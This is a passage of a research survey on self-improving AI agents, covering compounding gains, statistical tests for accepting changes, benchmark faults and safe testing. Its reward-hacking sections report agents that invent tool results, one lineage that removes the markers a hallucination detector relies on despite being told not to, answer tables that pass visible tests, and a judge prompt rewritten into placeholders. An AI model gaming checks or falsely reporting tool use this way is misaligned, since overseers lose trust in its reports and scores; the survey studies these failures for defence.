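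Srikanth and colleagues tested the link directly in what they call an ignition test. Version 47 had scored higher than the human-built agent on all four outside benchmarks, though only barely on FML-Bench. They put each agent in charge of the outer loop, starting from the same research agent, and ran each arrangement three times for 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with version 47 as the editor and 0.782 with the human-built agent. The runs with version 47 got close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but the results varied so much between runs that the team calls the test inconclusive. Three runs per editor could easily miss a moderate advantage, and the team says further runs would have been too expensive. Still, this is the test that bears most directly on compounding, and it didn't show the improvement that the argument depends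 on.

There is better evidence that gains carry over to other models and tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents kept much of their advantage with other models, AIDE²'s agents did well on a weather simulation unlike anything in the search, and evolved meta agents helped with mathematics grading. These results don't show that gains compound, however. When Zhang and colleagues let the hyperagents keep editing their meta agents for 200 rounds of the grading task, those that began with evolved programs reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. Earlier learning helped the hyperagents reach that level sooner but did not clearly raise their final scores.

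Gains may also fade as models improve. On ALE-Bench, version 85's harness helped all three models that Srikanth and colleagues tried, and Gemini 3 Flash with the new harness beat the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the old one. On MLE-Bench, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's results. A strong model may already do some of what a weaker model does only with a better harness.

The third premise concerns the balance between growing ability and growing difficulty. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have made the most careful attempt to put numbers on it, for AI research as a whole rather than for harnesses. They ask when progress would keep accelerating with no additional researchers or computing power. Their condition, in simplified notation, is

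$$r \times u \times k > 1$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency triples when it takes a third of the computation to train a model to a given level of ability. The second factor, $u$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point of AI capability on an index by the research organisation Epoch AI. The third, $k$, is the number of index points gained per unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency.

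Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so $r$ is about 1. They put $k$ at about 6.5. The condition then holds if $u$ is above 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. For a rough estimate of the actual figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this gives

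$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% per point, which is below the threshold. To see why that is too little, suppose algorithmic efficiency triples. This adds $6.5 \times \ln 3 \approx 7$ points of capability, and at 9% per point research effort grows by a factor of about 1.8. With $r$ at 1, effort would have to triple to keep up the pace. Progress therefore continues but slows down, unless laboratories add people or computing power.

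The estimate is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably an exaggeration, which would make the true figure even lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI's effect on research was probably growing, so the present value may be higher. The estimate for $r$ rests partly on data from 2024. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration now, but their model doesn't rule out that it will in the near future.

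Their model also shows how a feedback loop can work for a while and then stall. Suppose a job has two parts of equal cost and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Even if that part becomes free, the total cost falls only by half, and improving the part further saves nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Harness editing may be an example, since the Darwin Gödel Machine, the hyperagents and AIDE² all leave the model's weights unchanged, and no harness can make up for everything the model can't do.

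They also expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, such as running a finished model more efficiently, and less with network architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. If so, self-improvement would be slowest in network architecture.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same balance with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1. A rising benchmark curve is therefore not enough to show that gains compound. Showing this requires comparing old and new versions as editors, as the ignition test did, with enough runs to tell them apart.

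## When a measured gain is a real improvement

The self-editing systems described so far build on a change mainly because the new version scored well. A high score can come from a better program, from luck, or from tasks that measure the wrong thing. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would avoid this by adopting only changes that it had proved to be improvements. Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for trained networks or for the agents built on them, so developers rely on tests.

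### What a Gödel machine has to prove

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, starts with a utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximise. A typical one is

$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ is the present and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. The machine's program has two parts. One deals with the environment and may be an ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to the whole program, including itself.

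The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it takes as true. These describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, which events increase or decrease reward, what is known about the environment, and the machine's own starting program. The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. Each step of a proof either copies an axiom or applies a rule of logic to earlier steps, so true axioms can't lead to a false theorem. With each proof, the searcher also produces a possible rewrite of the machine's program. The machine carries out the rewrite only if the proof establishes that doing so now gives higher utility than leaving the program unchanged.

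If the machine keeps its current program, it continues to search, so the theorem must cover better rewrites that it might find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 105, but further searching would raise it to 120. The machine can't prove that switching now is better, because continuing to search has the higher expected reward. Schmidhuber therefore calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

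Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. A Gödel machine must therefore miss some real improvements, and with limited time it also misses those whose proofs are too long. For learned systems, the axioms are a more immediate obstacle. One can prove from the arithmetic of the layers that a network morphism, the kind of mutation LEMONADE uses, leaves a network's output unchanged. To prove that the larger network will classify more photographs correctly after training, one would need axioms about which photographs people will take and what they show, and would then have to derive how millions of weights respond to them. Schmidhuber's axioms may include probabilities, so randomness alone doesn't rule out a proof. But nobody can write axioms about photographs or programming tasks that are strong enough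 to imply such a theorem.

### The luckiest of 80 candidates

A test replaces the axioms with a sample of tasks. Suppose a search produces 80 candidates that are all equally good, with a true pass rate of 40%, and tests each on 60 tasks. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured pass rate and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{60}} \approx 0.063$$

or 6.3 percentage points. The highest of 80 independent results lies about 2.4 standard errors above the average, so the best candidate will typically score about 55%. The search seems to have gained 15 points, although no candidate is better than any other. If all the candidates attempt the same 60 tasks, an easy set raises all their scores together, and the luckiest one has a smaller lead.

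The example borrows its numbers from the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose staged testing partly corrects for such luck. If the lucky candidate solves 40% of the 140 extra tasks, its overall score drops to 44.5%. Luck alone cannot explain the system's rise from 20% to 50%, because the best of 80 agents with a true success rate of 20% would typically score about 33% on 60 tasks. But luck may well explain some of the individual gains along the way.

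Small gains are much harder to verify than large ones. To tell a pass rate of 40% from one of 42%, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.42 \times 0.58)}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}500$$

independent tasks. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500.

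### What better comparisons cost

Testing a candidate on held-out tasks, which played no part in producing or choosing it, removes any advantage it gained from luck during selection, so its score is as likely to be too low as too high. The tasks are no longer held out once somebody uses the result to choose a different candidate. AIDE², for example, used its hidden grade to choose between rewrites, so Srikanth and colleagues needed four other benchmarks to check whether the gains were real.

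A paired comparison gives both versions the same tasks and looks only at those where their results differ. Suppose both versions solve 36% of tasks, the new one alone solves another 6%, and the old one alone solves another 4%. The pass rates are again 42% and 40%, but the calculation now gives

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.10}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}000$$

where 0.10 is the share of tasks on which the versions differ. Pairing works best for small edits, which leave most results unchanged. Two unrelated agents with these pass rates would differ on about 48% of tasks, and pairing them would save almost nothing. The old version also has to attempt every new set of tasks alongside its challenger.

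Repeated runs reduce a different source of noise. The same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose an agent always solves 20% of tasks, solves another 40% half the time and never solves the rest. Its true pass rate is 40%, and one run on 60 tasks again has a standard error of 6.3 points. Averaging four runs takes four times the compute and lowers this only to 5.2 points. Even unlimited runs wouldn't bring it below 4.8, because the 60 tasks may be unusually easy or hard. Repetition helps more in a paired comparison, where both versions attempt the same easy or hard tasks.

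### Errors over many changes

A system that keeps editing itself also keeps taking the risk of a bad edit. If each of 50 adopted changes has a 5% chance of being harmful, and these chances are independent, the probability of at least one harmful change is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

When a test has a 5% error rate, more than 5% of the changes it passes can fail to be real improvements. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates are real improvements and 90 change nothing. On average, a test with 80% power and a 5% error rate passes eight of the 10 and 4.5 of the 90, so more than a third of the adopted changes are not improvements. That share grows as good ideas become rarer, which is likely late in a search.

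One remedy is to fix the total risk in advance and divide it between the tests. For example, 50 tests that each have a 0.1% chance of a false acceptance have at most a 5% chance of producing any. This holds even if the errors aren't independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual chances. In the example with 40% and 42%, the stricter tests need about 2.2 times as many tasks for the same power.

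Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, built the Statistical Gödel Machine around such a budget. A cheap screening test picks promising candidates. A confirmation test then compares each of them with the current version in $n$ paired trials. In one version of the method, the system adopts the candidate only if

$$\bar{x} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_k)}{2n}} > 0$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average improvement, $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible improvements in one trial, and $\delta_k$ is the error rate allowed for the $k$-th confirmation. The formula assumes very little about how the results vary, and this makes it demanding. If each trial gives −1, 0 or 1, an observed gain of 2 percentage points passes at an error rate of 5% only after about 15,000 trials.

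In a 2026 revision of the method, the allowed error rates are consistent with the rule $\delta_k = \delta/(k(k+1))$. With a total allowed error rate of $\delta = 5\%$, the first confirmation is allowed 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The sum never exceeds 5%, however many confirmations there are.

The revision also corrects the original results, and the corrections show that a strict acceptance rule gives no protection if the comparison behind it is wrong. In 2025 Wu and colleagues reported a certified gain of 5.51 points on CIFAR-100 from changing two training settings. They revised this to 1.54 points, based on 30 matched pairs of training runs, because the earlier figure used a different baseline. They also no longer count two other reported gains as certified, one on CIFAR-10 and one in a simulated landing task.

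A new experiment applied the procedure to two decisions. The system continued training an image classifier at several learning rates, chose the best result and compared it with its parent on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The first candidate was right on 3,941 images that its parent got wrong, and wrong on 954 that its parent got right, so the system adopted it. The next candidate scored 0.43 points higher than its parent on development data, but in the confirmation test it was right on 401 images that its parent got wrong, and wrong on 405 that its parent got right, so the system rejected it. On a final set of images, it was only 0.04 points ahead. Two decisions about a learning rate are weak evidence about long sequences of architectural edits.

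For longer sequences, Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs on a small numerical problem where they knew the true value of every option. When the system adopted whatever passed the screening, 76.5% of runs included at least one false acceptance. With the full method, none did, and average final performance rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the method used about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A separate confirmation test for each candidate, without a shared budget, also made no errors, used fewer evaluations than the full method and reached very slightly higher final performance.

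In another set of simulations, the shared budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all of that reduction came from blocking changes that had no effect, not harmful ones. The method also missed more real improvements, and final performance was lower in all four settings. These results support confirming candidates on new evidence, but give little reason to use a budget that covers the system's whole life.

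Such a budget may also stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of evidence available to each test has a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, however long the system runs. The allowed error rates shrink until a test of that strength can hardly ever meet them. To keep improving, the system has to collect more evidence for each later change.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) relax the goal by limiting the expected share of harmful changes among those accepted. Under their method, TRUST, each accepted change therefore frees some budget for later ones. They tested it on harnesses for answering questions and writing programs, in six combinations of benchmark and language model, with five runs of 30 rounds each. They applied the acceptance rules to 200 validation examples and measured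 the results on 300 separate examples. The table gives averages over the six combinations.

| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted changes that were not improvements (%) | Real improvements accepted (%) | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher validation score | 45.6 | 50.6 | 23.6 |
| Separate test in each round | 1.1 | 8.4 | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.8 | 14.3 | 24.8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, with the formula above | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

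The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes in all its runs with this formula, and none with an alternative formula. In the first row, nearly half of the changes accepted on a higher score alone were not improvements, yet the final gain was only about a point below TRUST's. A few large improvements evidently made up for many small losses. TRUST's main benefit was stability. Its largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 for the simple rule.

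TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings used, it ensures only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes lower the true score by 10 points or more. The percentages in the table are also uncertain, because 300 examples are too few to tell a small improvement from a small loss.

### When edits enlarge what a system can fit

An edit may improve a system's score by making it better at fitting whatever data it has, but the same edit may weaken the conditions under which the system can learn from limited data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this conflict the utility-learning tension.

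In their example, a system classifies numbers as positive or negative cases by the sign of a polynomial. With degree 1, it can only split the number line at a single point. With degree 9, it can match any labels on 10 different numbers, even labels assigned by tossing a coin, so a perfect fit to 10 examples is no evidence that it will classify an eleventh correctly. A standard measure of this capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Here it is the degree plus one. If the system raises the degree whenever this improves the fit, its capacity can grow without limit, even though each step looks like an improvement.

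Wang and colleagues prove that a learning guarantee valid for every possible distribution of data survives self-modification if and only if the capacity of all the versions the system could become, taken together, stays below some fixed limit. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because a single fixed classifier has a VC dimension of zero, but a system that can switch between all possible classifiers can fit any set of labels.

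They propose a rule with two gates. The new version must belong to a family with capacity at most $K$, chosen before anyone sees the validation data. It must also lower the validation error by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen margin and, apart from a constant factor,

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for $n$ validation examples and a risk of error $\delta$. The bound covers the whole family at once, so the system may reuse the same validation data for any number of edits. But the required gain is large. With $K = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 examples, $2\varepsilon$ is about 23 percentage points, and lowering it to 2.3 points takes 100,000 examples.

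It is unclear how much this matters for current systems. The theorem concerns a guarantee for the worst possible data, and losing it doesn't mean performance will fall. Large neural networks can fit random labels and often still do well on new data. The proof that learning can break down also assumes a system that gains utility from capacity itself. There is no obvious way to calculate $K$ for an agent that edits its harness. Still, an agent that adds tools, memories and retry loops to pass a fixed set of tests faces the same kind of risk as the polynomial. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to safety training, since human corrections are also a limited set of examples that a system has to generalise from.

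### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

Even a perfectly measured score is of limited use if the tasks don't measure the intended ability. The Darwin Gödel Machine chose its best-known agents by their scores on SWE-bench Verified, which grades a solution by running software tests that the agent cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

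The most common fault was a test that required one particular implementation. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that their task descriptions leave out. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, but the audit covered only tasks that models often failed, so the share of faulty tasks among the remaining 362 may be quite different.

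Some tests also seem too lenient. The research organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 software projects to review solutions that had passed the tests. The maintainers would not have accepted many of them into their projects.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen tasks or solutions during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks. Holding a task out of the search therefore doesn't guarantee that it is new to the underlying model. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, after the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

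Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, an error rate it called relatively low. Its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

These faults undermine the Darwin Gödel Machine's absolute scores more than its relative gain. The first and last agents used the same model and faced the same grader. If 16.4% of the tasks were impossible for both, the rise from 20% to 50% would be a rise from about 24% to 60% of the solvable tasks. Contamination alone can't explain the gain, because the model's weights, and therefore what it had memorised, never changed. OpenAI's audit didn't test that model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it doesn't show how much the model had memorised.

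Part of the gain could still be specific to the benchmark. A harness that makes several attempts gives the model more chances to recall a known fix. The search also used test logs to decide what to change, so it may have adapted the agent to the tests' peculiarities, even without a deliberate attempt to exploit them. The evolved agent's better results on Polyglot suggest that not all of the gain was specific to the benchmark.

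Comparisons between agents that use different models are less reliable, because one model may have memorised more solutions than another. Weng and colleagues' comparison of their group-evolving agents with human-designed ones has this weakness.

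## When a candidate raises its score without doing the task

A flaw in a benchmark does more harm when a search uses the benchmark's scores to select candidates. A developer who tests one agent on a flawed task gets a slightly wrong score, but a search that tests hundreds of candidates keeps the highest scorers, including any that score well because of the flaw. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing the task the score is meant to measure.

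Luck and overfitting also inflate scores, but they are easier to detect. A lucky score usually falls when someone repeats the test, and an overfitted design does worse on new tasks of the same kind. A hacked score may stay high in both checks. Suppose a script times a program but stops the clock when the program returns its first result. A program that leaves most of its work until after that result will look fast on every repetition and every new input, until someone times the whole job. Overfitting and hacking can overlap, as when a program stores the answers to the test tasks.

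Reward hacking doesn't require intent. If a random mutation exploits a flaw in the test, the score goes up, and selection makes more copies of that design. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers, and one of its four categories covers fitness functions that didn't capture what the experimenter wanted. Two of the cases involve simulated creatures that had no representation of the goal, so they couldn't have intended to evade it. Researchers who wanted creatures that walked got tall ones that fell over, which turned height into forward movement. When the goal was jumping, evolution produced a creature with a long pole for a body that somersaulted instead.

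A language model that writes candidates has been trained on text about tests and ways of cheating on them, so it may propose an exploit directly. Selection keeps the exploit whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone.

### False reports of tool use

Zhang and colleagues found reward hacking in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The language model in their agents sometimes responded to very long inputs by writing a tool request and an invented result, such as a list of passed tests, although no tool had run. The researchers ran the search for 150 rounds to see whether the agents could evolve a fix.

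The harness marked genuine tool use in its records. A detector searched the model's own text for those marks, which would mean the model was imitating a tool. Each candidate attempted three programming tasks. On each task, it earned one point if it didn't invent any tool use, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. Its score was its average across the three tasks.

One lineage first improved its records of tool use, then added filters that removed invented reports when no tool had run. This lineage scored 1.67, and Zhang and colleagues count it as an honest partial solution. The model may still invent results, but the filters keep false reports out of the output.

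Another lineage reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two edits. The second removed the marks the detector relied on, although the agent had been told not to change them. The detector then flagged nothing, even though the model was still inventing results. Comments in the edited code describe the change as a move to a more structured format, so it may have been ordinary tidying that ignored an instruction. A search that selects on this score would still choose it over the honest solution.

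Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents, and found that hacking was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it could not prevent hacking altogether, because the agent's own code produced the evidence that the detector examined.

### Hacking in longer searches

Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², measured how often reward hacking occurs in longer searches. It presented the results in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* at a workshop of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. Despite the title, the agents improved other programs, not their own harnesses.

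*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the study in full. The agents used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5 and saw one score while the team kept another hidden. For 43 kernels, the visible score was the kernel's speed when run alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole network that used it. The team counted a hack when the kernel alone got faster but training did not, or when the training test failed. For ten programming-contest problems, the agents saw results on some of the test cases and the hidden score covered the full set, a comparison that mostly detects overfitting.

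The study compared five configurations that differed only in their use of self-review, in which the model reads the search history and judges whether it is exploiting the test. One configuration had no self-review, three triggered it after a random 10%, 15% or 20% of steps, and one triggered it after every improvement in the visible score. Each search ran for 100 steps, with three runs for each combination of model, configuration and task.

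Across all configurations, 73.8% of the kernel searches and 46.8% of the contest searches improved the visible score without improving the hidden one. Without self-review, the three models' rates on kernels ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

On the kernel tasks, the reported hacking rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The study also describes these figures as the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a hidden gain. This may be why even the later figure is below the 73.8% for the same tasks.

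The rise doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of the gains was false. Early in a search, many tasks show no gain. Suppose that after 10 steps 40 of 100 tasks show a visible gain and 26 of those gains are hacks, while after 100 steps 90 tasks show a gain and 58 are hacks. The hacking rate has more than doubled, but about 65% of the gains were false at both points. The definition may also count some real improvements as hacking. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 1% of the total, which may not show up in a noisy measurement.

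### A lineage in which hacking fell

Srikanth and colleagues applied a similar test to the agents from AIDE², whose search had included no kernel tasks. The starting agent hacked in 55% of cases, version 47 in 39% and version 85 in 32%. Weco's human-built agent also hacked in 39%. The table compares this test with the kernel part of the workshop study.

| | Workshop study | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Steps, from 10 to 100 | Version of the agent, at 20 steps |
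| Language model | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Cases | 43 kernels | 38 pairs of a kernel and a network |
| Definition of a hack | Kernel faster alone, but training no faster or failed | Kernel over 2% faster alone, but less than half of the gain left in training, or a crash |
| Hacking rate | Rose from 26.4% to 57.8% | Fell from 55% to 32% |

These results are compatible, because the workshop study followed the same agents as they searched for longer, whereas the AIDE² test compares different agents at the same number of steps. Version 85 may hack less than its ancestor after 20 steps, but still hack more after 100 steps than it did after 20.

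The fall may have happened because AIDE² selects agents by a hidden grade, which penalises any habit that raises only the visible score. Nothing in the workshop study's searches penalised such habits. But a far simpler cause might alone account for much of the fall. Whenever version 85 prompts the model to write code, it adds that a hidden test will decide the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions.

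A third possible explanation is that the agents found fewer speedups. Under the definition, only kernels that run more than 2% faster can count as hacks, so finding fewer speedups would lower an agent's hacking rate without making it any more honest. Srikanth and colleagues say that their results don't identify which rewrites changed the agents' behaviour. A direct test would run the outer loop twice, selecting once on visible scores and once on hidden ones, and compare the hacking rates of the resulting agents.

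The percentages also come from small counts, 21 of the 38 pairs for the starting agent and 12 for version 85. A difference of nine pairs would be fairly unlikely by chance if the pairs were independent, but the same kernel can appear in several pairs. Version 85 leads the human-built agent by only three pairs, which is weak evidence of any difference. All the agents along this path come from a single run of the outer loop.

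### Whether stronger search brings more hacking

The workshop study's result fits the general argument that any practical measure fails to match its goal for some designs. A stronger search is more likely to find those designs, and selection then keeps them because they outscore designs that do the task.

Some measures leave no such gap. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's way of multiplying two matrices with 48 multiplications by working through the algebra, and a wrong method would fail. But most software has requirements that no test suite covers completely. Zhao and colleagues examined a compiler (a program that turns source code into a program a machine can run) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed all of a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. In most of the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid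 program that it should have rejected. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so it could not detect this problem.

Whether a search reaches an exploit depends partly on its search space. The AmoebaNet search could only rearrange eight operations inside a network, so no candidate could tamper with the scoring code. A language model that writes whole programs has no such limit. Even if only one candidate in 1,000 contains an exploit, the probability that at least one appears among $n$ independent candidates is

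$$1 - 0.999^n$$

or about 1% for 10 candidates and 63% for 1,000. Narrowing the search space lowers this risk but also excludes some genuine improvements.

An exploit is selected only if it scores higher than every genuine design. In one SpecBench run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a compiler. At one point it produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table, but it would have kept the genuine compiler if that had passed 98% of the visible tests.

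For the same reason, a search that uses a better model may hack less. SpecBench contains 30 projects, from a small file parser to an operating system. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check them in combination. Zhao and colleagues measure hacking by

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where the two $s$ terms are pass rates. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps. Giving the agents more steps did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it grew. So the argument has some support when "stronger" means a longer search against the same visible tests, but the evidence points the other way when it means a more capable model.

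The gap between visible and hidden test scores is a loose measure of hacking, because the hidden tests combine features, which is harder than building them separately. One agent's database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts didn't share the information that a combined query needs. Zhao and colleagues don't think this was deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, but code size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

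### Hiding and protecting the evaluator

Hidden scoring prevents an agent from adjusting its work directly to the score that counts. It is probably the most useful remedy, which is consistent with the AIDE² result and with hacking being less frequent when Zhang and colleagues hid their detector. But a search still adapts to any hidden score it selects on. Hidden tests also don't help with faults they share with the visible ones, so keeping the standard compiler suite secret would not have exposed the problem with invalid programs.

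The candidate should also be unable to edit the evaluator or the records that the evaluator examines. In the tool-use experiment, a log kept outside the agent's code would have blocked the exploit. Version 85 of AIDE² is a more benign example of the same weakness. On one task, the scoring script for the hidden data failed completely whenever a single test case failed, and the agent's code acquired a patch that prevents this. The patch made the score more accurate, but it shows that an agent's edits can affect hidden scoring, so other edits might be able to corrupt it.

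A candidate can cheat with only read access. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that found stored answers in their working environment and passed 100% of their tests, although their true ability was 68%. A fully protected evaluator would still not have stopped the creatures that fell over instead of walking, because they exploited the scoring formula without touching its code.

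### Using several measures

A design that exploits one check may fail another. If a typical exploit has a 10% chance of passing each of two independent checks, it has only a 1% chance of passing both. The checks have to have different weaknesses. For example, one could measure the speed of a kernel alone and the other the speed of a full training run.

Adding more visible tests is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents visible tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database project but rose by 25 points on the compiler project.

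A second test suite may not eliminate the table of stored answers if a multi-objective search treats the two suites as separate objectives. The table would score 97% and 0%, and the genuine compiler 53% and 43%, so neither dominates the other and both could be on the Pareto front. If no candidate beat 97% on the first suite, NSGA-II would keep the table as one end of the front. Requiring a minimum score on the second suite would exclude the table.

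### Review by people and by language models

People can also read the changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records every edit, and the one that disabled the detector is easy to find in the code, as a table of stored answers would be. The database program's fault is harder to see because each part looks reasonable on its own. Coding agents can also write more than their developers have time to read, and Srikanth and colleagues admit that it is unclear which components of their evolved agents matter.

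Language models can read much more code, but they miss things too. Zhao and colleagues cite one study in which language models detected reward hacking better than hidden tests did, and another in which GPT-5.2 caught only 63% of hacks. Suppose a search proposes ten different exploits and a judge has an independent 63% chance of catching each. At least one gets through with probability

$$1 - 0.63^{10} \approx 0.99$$

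and selection can then build on it. A detection rate that is useful for an occasional audit is therefore much less reassuring inside a long search.

The self-reviews in the workshop study had mixed results. On kernels, reviewing after every visible improvement lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1%. Reviewing after a random 15% of steps lowered it to 61.5%, but reviewing after 10% or 20% didn't help. There is no obvious reason why only the middle frequency should work, so chance may have played a part. On the contest problems, reviewing after every improvement raised the hacking rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

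Wahi describes a search that optimised the judge itself. One language model, the judge, rated code from 1 to 5, and another rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with placeholder text. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 for every quality. Those 3s happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's earlier ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder instructions.

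Six rounds of rewriting the scoring guide brought little lasting improvement in the judge's agreement with the reference scores. Wahi recommends treating a judge's verdict as advice and giving mechanical checks the final say, even over a change the judge has approved. In Wahi's own system, no component can both propose a change and apply it. Some of the system's test cases are impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

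The report comes from one author and covers ten sets of 9 to 100 cases, mostly contracts and compliance documents. In the code-quality set, a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 items. The incidents show how a judge can fail under selection, but not how often. A simple mechanical check that rejected any reply without ratings would have caught the empty instructions.

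## Testing and adopting new designs safely

A candidate can score well without gaming the test and still be unsafe to use. Suppose an evolved coding agent solves more tasks than its parent but deletes unrelated files in one run out of 200. The deletions do no damage in a sealed test environment but might do a great deal on a company's servers. Developers therefore have to judge separately whether a test is safe to run and whether passing it justifies adopting the candidate.

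### Containing the test

Running untested candidates posed little risk in the AmoebaNet search, because they only classified photographs and a bad one could at worst waste processor time. An agent with access to a command line can delete files, start other programs and send data over a network, and a search may run hundreds of such agents before anyone has read their code.

Zhang and colleagues ran every Darwin Gödel Machine agent in a sandbox, which kept the agent's commands from changing the host machine. The agents had limited network access, and a strict time limit stopped any run that hung or kept consuming resources. The team also limited the agents to editing Python code to do better on programming benchmarks, and did not use the evolved agents for real software development. The hyperagents ran under similar rules, in containers with a restricted workspace, no general access to outside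 networks, and caps on memory and computation. Zhang and colleagues also logged every prompt, tool call, code change and failure, and published the logs.

Both systems need the archive for the search, and it also serves as a safety record. If a reviewer finds a harmful edit in version 12, the archive shows which later versions descend from it. The team can then discard version 12 and its descendants and resume from version 11. This rollback undoes nearly everything inside a sealed container, but it can't recall an email or a software package that has already left the container.

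Rollback is also harder when a system changes its weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can reverse edits to text but can't precisely roll back changes to weights. They can restore the old version in full from a saved copy of its weights, but they can't easily remove one harmful behaviour from a network and keep everything it learned afterwards, as they could by deleting a line from a prompt.

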